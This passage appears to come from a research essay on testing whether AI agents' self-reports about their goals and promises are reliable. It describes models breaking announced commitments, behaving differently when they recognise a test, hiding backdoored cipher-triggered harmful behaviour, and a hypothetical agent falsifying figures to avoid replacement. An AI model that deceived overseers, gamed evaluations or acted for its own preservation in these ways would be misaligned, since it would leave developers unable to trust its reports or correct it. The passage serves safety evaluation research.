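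The experiment has to separate the different causes of a broken promise. One is that the agent could never have kept it. *Empty Commitments* tested four open-weight models without tools on requests such as reminders. In 45.9 percent of their replies, the models promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already. The deadline agent therefore needs access to the sources and enough time to read them.

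The deadline agent may also forget its promise. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) tested whether agents could remember errands while doing something else during a simulated week. The best set-up scored 65.1 percent on a measure that penalises both missed errands and actions at the wrong time. Reminding some copies of the deadline agent about its promise just before the temptation would show whether it had forgotten or changed its mind.

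The agent may also never have meant what it said. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models write a private plan, announce a move to the others and then choose, over ten rounds of six games. The models broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Where they broke the largest share, over 90 percent of the breaches were already in the private plan, so the models had not given in to temptation after the announcement. Some breaches were harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama 4 Maverick models kept announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off. A private plan is still only text that the model wrote, but asking the deadline agent for one would catch the most obvious cases of insincerity.

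An earlier study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), assigned the announcements to the models instead of letting them choose. Assigning them is a poor way to measure whether models keep their word, but it is a useful control here. Researchers can insert a promise the agent never made into its side of the conversation. If the inserted promise has the same effect as a real one, the effect comes from the words in the context window, and the agent's decision to promise adds nothing.

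### What the results might look like

The numbers below are invented results for three imaginary agents that took the whole test. Margins are in percentage points above the best outside prediction. With 400 tasks, margins of up to about 6 points could be due to chance.

| Invented result | Reliable agent | Glib agent | Drifting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of process reports | +1 | +2 | 0 |
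| Margin of attitude reports | +22 | +3 | +21 |
| Margin of intention reports | +24 | +1 | +4 |
| Margin of behaviour forecasts | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Shift in attitude reports towards accuracy after the hospital news | +30 | +34 | +31 |
| Shift in conduct towards accuracy after the hospital news | +27 | +2 | +28 |
| Finishes checking when tempted, after stating an intention | 85% | 56% | 57% |
| Finishes checking when tempted, without stating one | 55% | 55% | 56% |

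The reliable agent can't say what influenced a particular decision, but it can say what it values and what it will do. People seem to be in the same position. Both accounts apply to the agent, provided its attitude reports also changed to match its retrained goal and inserted promises worked less well than its own.

The glib agent's opinions about drug doses are sensible but don't influence its work. It answers questions by Evans's method, but the bridging condition fails, so neither account gives a developer a reason to rely on what it says. An interview alone could not distinguish it from the reliable agent, since its answers responded slightly more to the hospital news than the reliable agent's did.

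The transparency account holds for the drifting agent, but the agentialist account doesn't. A developer could ask the agent what it values and expect its work to reflect the answer, but would gain nothing by asking it for a promise.

The case for separating process reports from attitude reports would be weaker if researchers tested 30 models and found that only those with accurate process reports had accurate attitude reports. Both kinds of report would then probably depend on one ability to monitor internal states. That would favour the observational account and supply the missing premise that doubts about process reports extend to reports about goals. Any of these results would help show which account fits a given model in a given kind of work, but none would refute what philosophers say about people.

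### What a denial is worth

Developers most want to ask about harmful goals, and nearly every model will deny having one. Bayes' rule shows how much such a denial should reassure them:

P(harmful | denial) = P(denial | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(denial)

A developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her model has a harmful goal, and she asks it whether it does. Out of 1,000 models like hers, 100 would be harmful and 900 harmless. If 98 percent of the harmless ones deny having a harmful goal, that makes 882 denials. If 90 percent of the harmful ones also deny it, there are 90 more. Of the 972 models that deny it, 90 are harmful, so a denial lowers her estimate only slightly, from 10 percent to about 9.3 percent.

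If only 20 percent of harmful models deny it, 20 of the 902 denials are false, and the probability falls to about 2.2 percent. The denial can be worded identically in both cases, but its value depends on how often a harmful model would have said the same thing.

An admission is stronger evidence than a denial. If 10 percent of harmful models admit their goal and 2 percent of harmless ones wrongly claim to have a harmful goal, an admission raises the probability that a model is harmful from 10 to about 36 percent. If 80 percent of harmful models admit it, the probability rises to about 82 percent. If a model will repeat its answer when asked again, ten denials from it may be little better evidence than one.

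Training can make denials uninformative by causing every model to give them. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) draws on 206 open-weight models, including 67 for which the researchers had versions from before and after post-training. It proposes that post-training suppresses first-person claims to "unsafe" experiences, although the models still readily produce such claims for others. If developers similarly train models never to admit to harmful goals, harmful and harmless models will deny them equally often, and a denial will leave the probability at 10 percent.

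To estimate how often models with harmful goals deny having them, researchers can plant such goals in copies of a model and question the copies. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted goals resemble accidental ones. Shenoy and colleagues deliberately used models trained not to confess, but a model that acquires a goal by accident may have had no such training, or may have a stronger motive to hide the goal.

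### Agents that recognise the test

The experiment assumes that the agent behaves as it would at work. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that recognises a test may behave well because of the test, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Comparing reports with conduct doesn't remove the problem, because both can change together. An agent that recognises the deadline tasks as a test of diligence could say that it values accuracy, respond to the hospital news and resist the temptation, but later send unchecked figures to real users.

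Checking whether the agent mentions a test isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training may make them behave more safely even if they never mention being tested. Conversely, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because it so often said it was being tested. Such statements may be a poor indicator, but the evaluator's caution seems right because nobody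 could tell how the model would have behaved otherwise.

More realistic tasks improve the test. A 2026 post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a question about whether a tourist in Thailand should choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. People who compare the two are mostly animal advocates, so the wording alone may lead a model to the ethical answer, even if it doesn't suspect a test. Similarly, an agent that is given a single unchecked figure and a message about patient safety can easily guess what the researchers want. Researchers should put the decision in the middle of a long, dull job and the hospital's name in an attachment.

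*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that in realistic simulations of ordinary use, several measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, much closer than in traditional alignment tests. But a low rate of test awareness doesn't show how models behave when they are aware. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in one do not always occur together. With users' consent, the developer could compare the agent's conduct in the experiment with a sample of its real briefings. If it finishes checking in 85 percent of the tests but 50 percent of the real jobs, its reports predict only how it behaves in tests.

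### Goals that rarely show

Some goals would rarely affect a briefing. Suppose the agent would falsify figures to prevent its own replacement, but only one task in 10,000 gives it the opportunity. In 1,000 tasks, the researchers would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. They would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance, and a single case would still be weak evidence of whether the agent's reports were accurate.

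Researchers could create the opportunity on purpose, but a message announcing the agent's replacement is likely to make the model suspect a test. They could also look inside the model. Atkinson and colleagues mention rare behaviour as one reason for developing their attribution similarity measure, but the measure still needs examples of the decision to compare with the report. Perez and Long would first establish that the agent reports its common goals accurately, including kinds of goal it has had no practice in reporting, and then trust its reports of rare ones. That is a reasonable bet when the rare goal resembles the ones tested, but a poor one when the agent has a special reason to hide it.

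An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that self-reports can sometimes reveal what a model's ordinary behaviour doesn't. They fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise, so anyone who didn't know the cipher would have seen nothing wrong. They then attached the introspection adapter and had a second system summarise the models' answers into five guesses. This identified the hidden willingness to help at least once in seven of the nine models, and in 57.8 percent of attempts overall. The models never mentioned the cipher, so a developer would have known to look for a problem but not what triggered it.

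The researchers could do the same with the deadline agent. They could plant a goal in 100 copies that affects only one briefing in 10,000, then ask each copy about its goals without giving it a chance to act. The developer could then use the share of copies that deny the goal in Bayes' rule for her own agent, at least for goals that affect briefings as rarely as that one.
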